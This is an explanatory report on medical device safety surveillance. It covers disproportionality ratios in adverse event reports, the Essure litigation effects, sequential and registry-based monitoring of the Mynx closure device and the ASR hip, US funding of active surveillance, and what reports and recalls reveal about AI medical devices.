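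| Method | False alarms in shuffled data | Real signal found before the last quarter of 2014 | Real signal found after that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.9% | 28.6% | Under 2% |
| Bayesian | 3.3% | 41.8% | Under 2% |
| Sequential test, designed for repeated looks | Under 0.5% | 21.2% | 16.6% |

Every method eventually found the signal in all 1,000 simulations. The Bayesian method was usually the fastest, although such methods can delay a signal. The sequential test gave the fewest false alarms.

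The three-year lead is probably the most the method could have gained. Kelly and colleagues knew which device and which complaint to look for, and their program had learned its word groups from reports running to 2017. The numbers were also small, with pain reports rising from 9 to 26 in one quarter. Publicity may have contributed to that jump, since *Transvaginal mesh in Australia* found that press coverage of mesh injuries began between 2012 and 2016. Detection may not have been the main obstacle, because the regulator had already reviewed the device in 2008 and taken no action.

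Both tests also started from a device known to be harmful. A regulator that ran the calculation on every device and problem code would get a long list of signals, and these tests can't show how many would be worth investigating.

Still, the method costs very little because it is arithmetic on reports that the regulator already has. It also covers every product in the database, including obscure ones that nobody would pay to study. Many warnings start with these reports. The FDA relies mainly on direct reports and its own surveillance to flag device safety concerns, according to *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs* (Schneider, 2020).

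### Ratios are not rates

A PRR compares complaints with other complaints, so it can miss a product that is worse than its rivals in every way. A product that fails ten times as often as its rivals, but in the same proportions, has a PRR of 1 for every type of complaint. A product's PRR can also rise when the product improves. If the maker of the product with 200 reports fixes a battery fault that accounted for 100 of them, the share of reports that are for "incorrect result" rises from 40 in 200 to 40 in 100. The PRR doubles to 8, although the product gives no more wrong results than before.

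Report counts are easier to interpret when the number of uses is known. For surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found that annual reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while annual procedures rose 10-fold. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. The researchers could calculate this rate only because the manufacturer published the number of procedures.

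Duplicate reports alone can create a signal. If the 40 "incorrect result" reports came from 10 events with four records each, and the other reports had no duplicates, the corrected share would be 10 in 170, and the PRR would fall from 4 to about 1.2.

Vague codes hide differences between problems. MAUDE's very common code for incorrect or imprecise readings could cover both an expired test strip and a badly calibrated algorithm. In openFDA's tally, another 67,215 reports identified no device or use problem. Coding can be even less informative for individual products. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* (Pane, Verhamme and colleagues, 2020) found that the device problem was "unknown" in 44.9% of 2,377 reports on one type of implant.

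Better codes would help, and regulators have begun to consider AI in their coding guidance. One of the 20 worked examples in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's guide (IMDRF, 2026) is an AI failure in reading a chest X-ray.

### Essure and the lawsuits

Publicity and lawsuits can change the number and mix of reports. Pane and colleagues call the effect of media coverage "notoriety bias". The clearest case is Essure, a permanent contraceptive consisting of metal coils placed in the fallopian tubes. The FDA approved it in 2002, and Bayer, which had bought the original maker, stopped selling it in the United States at the end of 2018.

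The annual number of reports of suspected injuries rose from 25 in 2010 to 1,788 in 2014, according to ICIJ's *Essure injury complaints buried by Bayer, lawsuits claim*. The table continues from 2017 with figures from FDA's *Problems Reported with Essure*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Reports received | Share citing litigation | Reports not citing litigation (approximate) |
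|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,854 | 73% | 3,200 |
| 2018 | 6,000 | 73% | 1,600 |
| 2019 | 15,083 | 95% | 800 |
| 2020 | 16,086 | 91% | 1,400 |
| 2021 | 3,701 | 63% | 1,400 |
| 2022 | 1,606 | 44% | 900 |
| 2023 | 3,626 | 76% | 900 |
| 2024 | 803 | 27% | 600 |

Reports peaked in 2020, after sales had ended. Between 2017 and 2020 the total rose 36%, while reports that did not cite litigation fell by more than half. The FDA warns that the litigation reports may repeat information it already had. Bayer also submitted 57,802 events taken from social media posts it had received in the lawsuits. Most of the posts were written between 2014 and 2016, so dating the events by when the FDA received them would place them about five years too late.

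Lawsuits also affect which problems people report. A woman who needed surgery to remove her Essure implant has more reason to see a lawyer than one with mild pain. In 2017 and 2018, 85% of Essure reports mentioned removal, and 80% of those cited litigation. A high PRR for removal would therefore partly reflect who was suing.

Reports that come from lawsuits may still be true, and the low report counts in the years before them may have been more misleading. ICIJ reports that the original maker received more than 16,000 complaints about Essure from 2008 to 2010 and passed 183 on to the FDA. Bayer replied that the law did not require it to report the disputed complaints, and it rejected the plaintiffs' analysis of them as flawed. Some complaints surely weren't reportable. Even so, an analyst looking at the 25 reports from 2010 would have had little chance of finding a pattern. Publicity later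 led women to submit thousands of accounts themselves.

Those accounts also included harms that few people would have thought to measure. Through 2024, Essure reports included the code for fatigue 7,246 times and the code for hair loss 5,116 times. The reports can't establish that the device caused either, but a study designed to count pregnancies and perforations might never have recorded hair loss.

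### How one product can hide another's signal

Many reports about one product can mask a signal from another by raising a complaint's share of reports in the comparison group. Suppose a rival contraceptive device has 100 reports, 30 of which mention pain. Other contraceptive devices, excluding Essure, have 2,000 reports, 200 of which mention pain. The rival's PRR is 0.30/0.10 = 3, which is a signal.

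Essure's 73,678 reports carry about 41,000 codes for pain. If each of those codes belongs to a different report, adding Essure to the comparison group raises pain's share of that group to about 54% and lowers the rival's PRR to roughly 0.55. The rival would then appear to cause unusually little pain, even though nothing about it had changed.

When reports about one product dominate the database, the analyst can remove them and run the calculation again. This is simple when the product is as well known for its reports as Essure, but harder when the analyst doesn't know that one product is dominating. Wrong AI results are harder to pick out in MAUDE because the code that fits most of them is also one of the most common. Comparing only similar products would reduce this problem, but it creates a worse one when those products use the same AI model, because a fault in the model could increase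 reports for all of them and no single product would stand out.

### Products that share a model

Infusion pumps from different manufacturers usually have different designs, so most of them won't share a fault. AI products from different companies may all use the same developer's model. If that model has a fault, the products in the comparison group have it too.

Take the product with a 20% share of "incorrect result" reports, and suppose that its model is responsible. Products on other models have a share of 5%. The PRR depends on how many of the comparison group's reports come from products that use the faulty model:

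| Comparison reports from products on the same model | "Incorrect result" in the comparison group | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 8.75% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 16.25% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 20% | 1.0 |

The PRR drops below the usual threshold of 2 once a third of the comparison reports come from products on the same model. However severe the fault is, the PRR cannot exceed 1/s, where s is the fraction of comparison reports that come from products with the same fault. If half of them do, the PRR cannot rise above 2.

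The Australian mesh data show a similar effect. By the end of 2017, pain appeared in 77 of 102 reports on pelvic mesh and 8 of 46 on hernia mesh, which gives a PRR of 4.3. It also appeared in 37 of 84 reports on other kinds of mesh. Adding those reports to the comparison group halves the PRR to 2.2, and comparing against them alone gives 1.7. The ratio falls whether the other kinds of mesh shared the fault or their patients had pain for other reasons.

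For AI, the best remedy is to compare models instead of products. Suppose ten products have 200 reports each, and five of them use the faulty model. Each of those five has a PRR of 1.7 when compared with the other nine products, so none produces a signal. If the analyst pools the five, 200 of their 1,000 reports are for an "incorrect result", compared with 50 of 1,000 for the other five products, and the PRR is 4 again.

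Pooling reports by underlying model requires every report to name the model and version, which users often don't know and deployers may not want to disclose. It also fails if nearly every product uses the same model or if competing models share the fault. The analyst could then compare AI products with older software that does the same job, or with every other kind of product. However, Kelly and colleagues got unstable results when they compared pelvic mesh with all other devices. Similar products make the fairest comparison, but similar AI products are also the most likely to share the fault.

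### What language models add

Much of what a regulator needs is in the narrative part of a report, and simple text searches are a poor way to extract it. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, found 5,558 uses of "death" and related words in 4,994 reports, but only ten of those reports recorded a death as the outcome. Most of the other uses were in statements that nobody had died or that a death was unrelated to the device.

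Reading reports carefully can also find harms that the codes miss. Madris Tomes, the former FDA analyst, found 303 reports of fetal death linked with Essure, according to RAPS's *Congressman says more than 300 fetal deaths*. The FDA had counted five because it included only reports marked as deaths. Bayer disputed the allegations, according to RAPS's *Bayer refutes congressman's claims on Essure safety*. The FDA has since counted 2,346 reported pregnancy losses, including elective terminations, of which only about two dozen appear in reports marked as deaths. It says it cannot tell whether the device caused the losses.

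Large language models make it practical to read a whole database this way. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign new codes to 1,841 MAUDE reports on AI devices without seeing the manufacturers' codes. Human reviewers then judged about 90 reports where the model's codes differed from the manufacturer's. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's event type 88% of the time and its device problem 74% of the time.

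In one case, a stroke patient who could not communicate stopped breathing during an MRI scan and died. The manufacturer had classified the event as an injury. GPT-4.1 classified it as a death, and all four reviewers agreed. They also all agreed with its reclassification of three reports from death to malfunction.

Recoding the reports can change which problem stands out. The manufacturers' second most common code was "poor quality image", which could have led an analyst to look for a fault in the algorithm. GPT-4.1's second most common code was "defective component", because many of the narratives described a broken ultrasound probe.

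The reviewers agreed with one another only 81% of the time on event type and 76% on device problem, so their preferences are an imperfect standard. When Li and colleagues had AI models judge the event type codes, GPT-4.1 preferred its own codes in 86% of cases that were not ties, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred GPT-4.1's codes in 67%. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

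Even modest error rates can hide a signal when the complaint is uncommon. The program in the mesh study counted 22% of the pelvic mesh reports that did not describe pain as if they did. If a language model made that mistake equally often for "incorrect result", it would add 35 false cases to the product with 200 reports and about 4,150 to the comparison group. The PRR would fall from 4 to about 1.5. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for classifying device reports, also tests how well models estimate their own uncertainty. Those estimates could help a regulator choose which reports a person should check.

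Judging cause is harder than assigning codes. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes an earlier test on drug reports in which the best combination of model and method reached 63.3% agreement on the final causality rating. Xia, Zhu and colleagues warn in *Analysis Model for Infant Incubator Adverse Events Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that general-purpose models lack specialist knowledge and sometimes invent facts. A model asked for a cause may therefore give a plausible one that the report doesn't support.

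Language models may help most with AI failures by letting analysts create a category after the reports arrive. For example, no device code covers an answer that was correct but left out the deadline. A regulator that suspected this problem could have a model search years of old narratives for it, then calculate a PRR for the new category. But the search would find only what reporters had written down. In the hip implant reports, manufacturers recorded examining the device in 18% of cases, so most narratives could not have contained the results of an examination.

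## Active surveillance: counting uses as well as failures

Even a language model that searches old reports well can find only what somebody chose to write down. Active surveillance instead starts from a list of everyone who received the product, whether or not they complained. One such list is a registry, in which hospitals record every operation of a certain kind, along with the device used, some facts about the patient and the outcome. An analyst can then divide failures by uses to get a rate, which is impossible with MAUDE alone. Where no registry exists, hospitals' electronic records or insurers' billing claims can sometimes supply both numbers.

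### How many uses it takes

Suppose one product fails in 1.5% of uses and its rival in 1.0%. The number of uses of each product that an analyst needs in order to tell them apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.015 and 0.010, n is about 7,700.

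Those uses include about 116 failures of the first product and 77 of the second. If people report 1% of failures, a passive system would receive about one report on each product. The worse product would have more reports only about 45% of the time. Otherwise, the two would tie or the better product would look worse.

The number of uses needed rises steeply as the share of failures on record falls:

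| Share of failures recorded | Recorded failure rates | Uses needed of each product |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5% and 1.0% | 7,700 |
| One in ten | 0.15% and 0.10% | 78,000 |
| One in a hundred | 0.015% and 0.010% | 785,000 |

The last two rows also assume that people record the same share of failures for both products. If they don't, more data will not help.

### Watching a rate as the data arrive

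If a product is hurting people, waiting for all 7,700 uses before looking at the results prolongs the harm. But every look is another chance to mistake bad luck for a fault. An analyst who applies an ordinary 5% test every quarter for eleven quarters has roughly a 20% chance of at least one false alarm about a product that is no worse than the others.

Sequential methods set stricter thresholds to allow for this. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tried one of them, the risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio test, on deaths within 30 days of heart bypass surgery in Massachusetts. The test keeps a running score for each hospital:

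1. The analyst chooses an increase worth detecting. Here it was a doubling of the odds of death, so the odds ratio (OR) is 2.
2. The analyst chooses the acceptable risk of a false alarm (α = 5%) and of missing a real doubling (β = 10%).
3. These choices fix two limits. The upper one is ln[(1 − β)/α]/ln(OR) = 4.17, and the lower one is −ln[(1 − α)/β]/ln(OR) = −3.25.
4. For each patient, a statistical model built on earlier patients estimates the risk of death, p. The analyst converts it to s = ln(1 − p + OR × p)/ln(OR).
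5. The score starts at 0. If the patient dies, it rises by 1 − s, and if the patient survives, it falls by s.
6. A score at the upper limit raises an alarm. At the lower limit, the analyst concludes that the odds have not doubled.

For a patient with a 2% risk of death, s is 0.029, so a death adds 0.971 and a survival subtracts 0.029. For a patient with a 10% risk, a death adds only 0.862 and a survival subtracts 0.138, so a hospital isn't penalized for taking very sick patients. If every patient had a 2% risk, five deaths among the first 25 patients would raise an alarm. So would ten deaths among the first 200, where about four would be normal. If the first 114 patients all survived, that would clear the hospital.

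The score measures how much better the results fit a doubling of the odds than normal odds. At the upper limit, the results are 18 times as likely under a doubling (2 to the power 4.17 is 18). If the hospital's odds are normal, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 18 is at most 1 in 18, or 5.6%, even if the analyst checks the score after every patient.

Matheny and colleagues ran the test on 23,020 operations, covering 83 hospital-years (one hospital for one year). The state's annual reviews had found unusually high mortality in five of those hospital-years. The test flagged all five and raised one false alarm. Because the state's reviews were also statistical, this agreement doesn't show whether both methods were right. But the test could have alerted hospitals much sooner. At one hospital, the public learned of the first problem two to nearly three years after the state had collected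 the data.

A test designed to find a doubling may miss a 20% increase. Finding smaller increases takes more patients, and the right size of increase to test for depends on how serious the harm is and how many false alarms somebody has time to investigate.

### A device for closing arteries

*Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) is the main demonstration on a medical device. It monitored the Mynx, which seals the hole left in the leg artery after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The study used DELTA, a free program that reruns a safety analysis whenever new data arrive. The data came from CathPCI, a national registry that covers about 90% of these procedures in the United States.

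Patients who get one device may differ from those who get another, so the team used propensity matching. A statistical model used 15 facts about each patient, including age, sex, diabetes and kidney function, to estimate the probability that the patient would receive the Mynx. DELTA then paired each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same probability but had received a different closure device within six months of the Mynx patient's procedure. Every quarter, it repeated the matching on all the data so far and compared complications in the two groups.

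DELTA raised an alert if the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero. To allow for repeated looks at the data, the team widened the intervals using an adapted O'Brien-Fleming method, which is strictest at the start. In the standard version with five planned looks, the first requires a difference of 4.56 standard errors and the last only 2.04, close to the 1.96 used in an ordinary test.

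The study included 73,124 patients who received the Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013, and these were the results:

| Outcome | Mynx | Other devices | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.59 (1.42 to 1.78) |
| Bleeding at the puncture site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.62) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.23 (1.13 to 1.34) |

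The first alert came after three quarterly uploads, or nine months of data, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017). Resnic and colleagues confirmed all the alerts in another 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015. Other closure devices did not set off similar alerts.

No individual doctor could have found this. A cardiologist who used the Mynx 100 times a year would expect 1.2 complications, compared with 0.8 for the alternatives. In most years, they would see one or none with either. Each complication was also a known risk of the procedure, so doctors had little reason to blame the device.

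Reports still played a part, because the team chose the Mynx after earlier reports had raised suspicions about it. In an older case, the FDA received nearly 2,000 reports of serious problems with closure devices between 1996 and 2000, including 36 deaths. *Postmarket Surveillance of Vascular Closure Devices* (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2013), an article by FDA staff, reports that the agency then had registry data analyzed and found that one device, Vasoseal, carried 2.38 times the odds of bleeding or vascular complications. The manufacturer voluntarily withdrew it. In both cases, passive reports suggested what to investigate, and registry data made it possible to calculate the rate of complications.

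DELTA can run 50 such analyses at once, so in principle it could search for problems that nobody yet suspects. But the correction for repeated looks doesn't account for running many analyses. If each of the 50 has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there will be two or three false alarms on average even if every device is fine.

### What happened after the alert

The FDA helped pay for the Mynx study, and two of its staff were co-authors, but the device stayed on the market. Resnic told Reuters Health that the agency was considering whether to act, but that complication rates were still within the bounds it had accepted before approval (Fox News, *Database analysis confirms more complications with artery sealing device*). An editorial published with the study urged the FDA to alert doctors. The manufacturer, Cardinal Health, replied that it had data supporting the product's safety.

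The FDA does not appear to have issued an alert or a recall over the finding. In June 2024 it approved a new Mynx product for closing veins, according to FDA's *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*. That is a different device for a different use, so the approval doesn't show what the FDA concluded about the earlier one.

Warning doctors would have had little downside, because closure devices are mostly a convenience (a nurse can stop the bleeding by pressing on the artery) and other brands did the same job with fewer complications. There is a case for the FDA's restraint, since the extra risk was about one complication per 220 patients and a device can perform worse than its rivals while still meeting the standard for approval. But the first alert used nine months of data, on patients treated by about September 2011, and doctors had to wait over five years for the result,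 until the study came out in January 2017.

Starting surveillance earlier would have helped too. In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues added patients from July 2009 onward and reran the analysis as if in real time. The first alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year sooner than before. Doctors implanted another 24,949 Mynx devices in the year between the two alert dates.

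The same paper estimates that a recall at that point might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications, which looks too high. The 109,857 Mynx patients in the study had about 1,320 complications, and about 800 would have been expected with other devices. The excess over the whole four years was therefore about 520, and only part of it came after the alert. The estimate seems to count every later complication, including those that would have occurred with the replacement devices.

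### The metal-on-metal hip

Joint registries follow patients for much longer. They record revision as their outcome, meaning a second operation to replace or remove the artificial joint. The ASR, an artificial hip made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. Wear could release cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy sold two versions, one that capped the patient's own thigh bone and one that replaced the whole joint.

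Australia's national joint registry reported in 2007 that patients with the first version were having more revisions than expected, and later reported the same of the second. DePuy stopped selling the ASR in Australia in December 2009. It recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that about 12% of the first version and 13% of the second were revised within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them.

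Surgeons in other countries kept implanting the hip during the three years between the first registry warning and the worldwide recall. The United States had no national joint registry then, so American surgeons depended on foreign data about a product they were using. The FDA has since used such data. In one of its published examples of evidence from routine care, two foreign national registries provided surveillance of a total hip replacement.

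Sample size was much less of an obstacle here than with the Mynx. By the same formula, distinguishing a 13% failure rate from a 4% rate takes only about 150 patients in each group. But each patient has to live with the hip for five years first, and no sequential test can shorten that wait.

### What the records leave out

Even a good registry can't rule out confounding, in which a difference between patients looks like a difference between products. Doctors may have chosen the Mynx for arteries that were harder to close, according to an editorial summarized in the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017). The editorial also mentions a learning curve. The registry did not record exactly where doctors punctured the artery, so matching could not correct for differences in puncture site.

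If a difficult artery tripled the risk of complications and 10% of the comparison patients had one, about 45% of the Mynx patients would need to have had one to produce a relative risk of 1.59 with no fault in the device. Such a large imbalance seems unlikely after matching on 15 factors, though a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

CathPCI also stops at discharge, so the study missed any bleeding that began after a patient went home. Billing claims can follow people for years if they keep the same insurer, but they usually don't identify the device. *Attribution of Adverse Events Following Coronary Stent Placement* points out that they also contain little clinical detail. Resnic and Majithia (2017) recommend linking registries to long-term health data, so that one source identifies the device and the other records what happened later.

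Active surveillance misses harms that nobody codes, such as the hair loss in the Essure reports, so investigators still need passive reports to help them decide what to count.

Checking records carefully also takes time. Massachusetts reviewed every bad outcome by hand, and even after years of improvement it published results 15 months to two years after the operations. Michael Matheny, who developed DELTA with Resnic, told Vanderbilt that companies often begin altering a device within two or three years of launch and can then say that old findings no longer apply. Matheny considered nine months fast enough for devices, but that would be too slow for an AI model that its developer replaces twice a year.

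### The slow growth of the US system

In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up active surveillance of drugs, and the agency built a system called Sentinel, which analyzes insurance claims and health records held by many organizations. In 2012 Congress specified that the system must include devices. Adding them was hard because a hospital's claim generally leaves out the unique device identifier, whereas a pharmacy claim identifies the exact drug.

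For devices, the FDA has relied on a separate effort, the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST). GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) reports that a coordinating center opened in 2016 and a shared computing system was ready for research by July 2021. Patient records stay with the hospitals, which run the analyses and send back only totals.

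Before using real patients' records, NEST tested DELTA on simulated records in which another team had planted differences between devices. Hirsch, Cha and colleagues report that six of the seven methods, including the sequential probability ratio test, met their targets, while the seventh, a way of weighting patients, failed. This is a useful check of the software, but simulated records don't contain the unmeasured differences that make real ones hard to interpret.

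By March 2024, 19 organizations were contributing data to NEST's research network, but the surveillance system was much further behind. The FDA planned to start with two types of device by December 2024: duodenoscopes, which are tubes for viewing the small intestine and have spread infections, and devices for removing gallbladders, such as surgical robots. It wanted data on at least 10 million patients. Starting in February 2024, NEST and its contractor approached 14 possible data partners, and by April one had agreed.

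The FDA planned to add four devices a year to active surveillance in 2025 and 2026, which would bring the total to ten by now. It is unclear how much of that plan it has carried out. Even ten devices would be a tiny part of the market, and the FDA took about 11 years after the 2012 law to choose the first two.

Active surveillance costs little. DELTA cost $2 million to develop. The FDA estimated that the national system would cost $8 million a year. It had set aside $5 million and asked Congress for the other $3 million for 2024, but didn't get it. The Inspector General estimated that Medicare spent $1.5 billion on seven faulty heart devices, which would fund the system for more than 180 years. Surveillance would pay for itself by preventing a small fraction of that spending.

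Industry money is also mostly unavailable. Since 2002, drug companies' fees can fund safety monitoring, but device companies' fees go mainly to reviewing new products. The FDA proposed changing this in the 2022 negotiations, but the industry did not agree. Officials told GAO that without new money, active surveillance would take funds from other work, such as investigating the reports already being received.

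A 2025 editorial in The BMJ, *Active postmarketing device surveillance as a legislative priority*, argues that supporting surveillance based on routine health data is essential to making devices safer. As quoted by the BMJ Group, the editorial describes MAUDE as a useful addition to such a system, particularly if the FDA fixes problems such as late reporting. GAO's findings support the call for legislation. The FDA can make manufacturers put an identifier on a device but cannot make hospitals record it, and it thinks current law probably rules out using device fees to set up the system. The current fee law runs until 2027, so Congress will soon have an opportunity to change at least the rules on how those fees can be used.

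### Outcomes recorded independently of the product

All of these methods depend on an outcome that somebody records independently of the product. A hospital records a transfusion because a patient needed blood, and a joint registry records a revision because a surgeon operated again. Neither has to suspect the device, and a fault in the hip does not keep the second operation out of the record. The independence is not perfect, since after a recall surgeons may examine patients more closely and replace hips they would otherwise have left alone.

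An AI tool can have roughly that effect. Suppose one tool for reading scans misses a disease in 1.5% of patients and a rival misses it in 1.0%. When a doctor accepts a wrong reading, the chart records the patient as healthy, and an analyst who checks the tool against the chart finds no error. If nine in ten misses go unrecorded this way, the recorded miss rates fall to 0.15% and 0.10%, and the analyst needs 78,000 uses of each tool to detect the difference instead of 7,700.

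The problem would be worse if the less accurate tool were also more persuasive. If 95% of its misses and 90% of the other tool's went unrecorded, the recorded rates would be 0.075% and 0.10%, and the less accurate tool would look safer. Collecting more charts would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The remedy is to use an outcome the tool can't influence, such as a later biopsy or a second reading by someone who hasn't seen the tool's result.

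Outside medicine, independent records of outcomes sometimes exist, but the organizations that hold them don't hold the records of use. Election officials know which mail ballots they rejected, whatever caused the voter's mistake, and a chatbot's developer knows what it told people about the rules, but neither knows which of the rejected voters had asked the chatbot. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day reaches 7,700 uses in about 11 minutes, but calculating how often its answers caused people to lose their vote would require linking the two sets of records.

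## What device surveillance has recorded about medical AI

A program that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk of disease can be a medical device under US law. Its manufacturer then has the same duty to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions as a company that makes infusion pumps. Adverse event reporting therefore covers this kind of medical AI, but it has picked up little about it so far.

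### 943 reports in fourteen years

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE reports from 2010 through 2023 for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports, or about 67 a year. The FDA now receives over two million reports a year. The devices had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, and an app-based blood glucose meter had 275. The other 349 reports cover at most 349 devices, so more than half of the 823 devices must have had no reports.

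The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its own table doesn't support the 98% figure. The four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and it takes 12 of the 20 types to pass 98%. Reports on AI devices are concentrated, but it is doubtful that they are more concentrated than reports on other devices. A high count also doesn't mean a product is bad, since, as Babic and colleagues point out, the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting than others.

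Reporters classed 857 of the events (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, neither of which seems to have had anything to do with the device. Among devices without AI, malfunctions make up 77%. The reports on AI devices also leave out more:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
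| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper's own counts give 65% for the second row, which is still well above 43%.)

Because two products dominate the sample, the habits of two companies could explain much of this difference. The missing locations matter most for AI, because a tool that works well on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. None of the 943 reports gave a location, so nobody could use them to find out where a tool was failing.

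### What the reports describe and what they leave out

Most reports on the microbe system describe a wrong identification, often because the system's library of known microbes was too limited. Such an error can be life-threatening, but the reports rarely make clear how serious the error was. Most of the glucose meter reports describe wrong readings. People may have noticed these errors only because they could check a glucose reading with a second meter and a microbe's identification with another lab test.

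A product with very few reports can still be dangerous. MAUDE held only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff monitor patients' vital signs remotely. In both cases, the system failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but the same failure might seriously harm another patient.

The reports have no category for drift, poor calibration or worse performance in one group of patients. They also have none for instability, which means giving very different answers for nearly identical patients. Computer scientists define stability with a limit called the Lipschitz property:

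|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y)

Here f(x) and f(y) are the tool's outputs for two patients, d(x, y) measures how much the patients differ, and K is a fixed number. Suppose two patients differ only in a trivial detail of how a technician took the scan, and the tool estimates a 10% chance of cancer for one and 70% for the other. At least one of those figures is badly wrong. But an adverse event report describes one patient, and either figure looks reasonable alone.

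### Data, algorithm or use

In an earlier study that Babic and colleagues cite, researchers read 266 MAUDE reports on 25 machine-learning devices, received between January 2015 and October 2021. They sorted the reports by where the problem arose:

| Source of the problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data into the device | 218 | 82% |
| The device's own processing | 28 | 11% |
| Settings or other input from the user | 11 | 4% |
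| Use contrary to the device's instructions | 7 | 3% |

The first row mostly reflects broken machinery rather than bad data. In 203 of the 218 cases, the device captured no data at all, and 184 of those involved a single model of mammography machine, with faults such as scans stopping midway and parts moving without a command. Of the 82 reports that don't involve that model, about 34 (41%) concern problems getting data in. Another 25 concern errors by the algorithm, which is 30% of these reports but only 9% of the full set.

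Use problems were rarer than device problems but more often harmful. Ten of the 18 use problems hurt a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules probably account for part of this difference, since they cover some harmless malfunctions but no harmless user errors. User errors in MAUDE therefore look more dangerous than user errors in general.

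The most instructive cases involved a heart monitor sold for home use. Five users had a heart attack while the monitor showed a normal heart rhythm. The monitor detects certain irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, a limit given on its label, and a heart attack can occur while the rhythm is normal. One user delayed seeking care because of the result. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error. But a frightened person with chest pain has no evident reason to doubt a "normal" result. This makes it a plausible-looking failure even though the output was correct, and it came to light because a heart attack is hard to miss.

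This is an early result from a small number of devices, and most AI devices have reached the market since. It also covers largely different products from the later study. The earlier researchers excluded blood glucose meters because they found no evidence of machine learning in the meters' approval documents, whereas Babic and colleagues counted 275 reports on one. The later dataset also can't include all 184 reports on the mammography machine, because only the microbe system and the glucose meter have more than 101 reports in it. Researchers have not settled which devices contain AI, and that has to be decided before anyone can say how AI devices fail.

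### Recalls without reports

Recalls offer a partial check on the reports, because a company that recalls a product has found something wrong with it. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorized between November 1995 and August 2024. They searched MAUDE and a database of field safety notices (manufacturers' announcements of corrective action) from regulators in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorization.

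| Where the device had a record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching record in either database, and only 14 had one in MAUDE. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because a company may have found the fault itself and recalled the product before anyone had a reason to report it. The researchers also searched by manufacturer and device name, so they would have missed reports filed under a different name. The 22 recalls show that the lack of a record is poor evidence that a device is sound, but they don't prove that anyone failed to report a problem.

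When a device does have a record, that record seems more informative. Companies recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a record (27%), ten times the share among devices without one. Part of this difference is circular, since a European notice may announce the same correction as the recall, and news of a recall can prompt people to send reports.

Ren and colleagues also estimated how strongly different reported problems were associated with recall. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices (39%) with reported use problems, meaning problems in how people used them, compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for device type and other characteristics, the hazard ratio was 3.3, meaning that at any given time a device with a use problem was about three times as likely to be recalled. But the 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model,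 ran from 0.97 to 10.7. The ratio for reports coded "insufficient information" was almost the same, at 3.1 (0.90 to 12.9). The paper describes use problems as triggering recalls, but the data show only that the same devices had both.

With 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, the study could not estimate the risk of recall precisely. For one typical kind of device that had a use problem in the European notices and no clinical study, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%.

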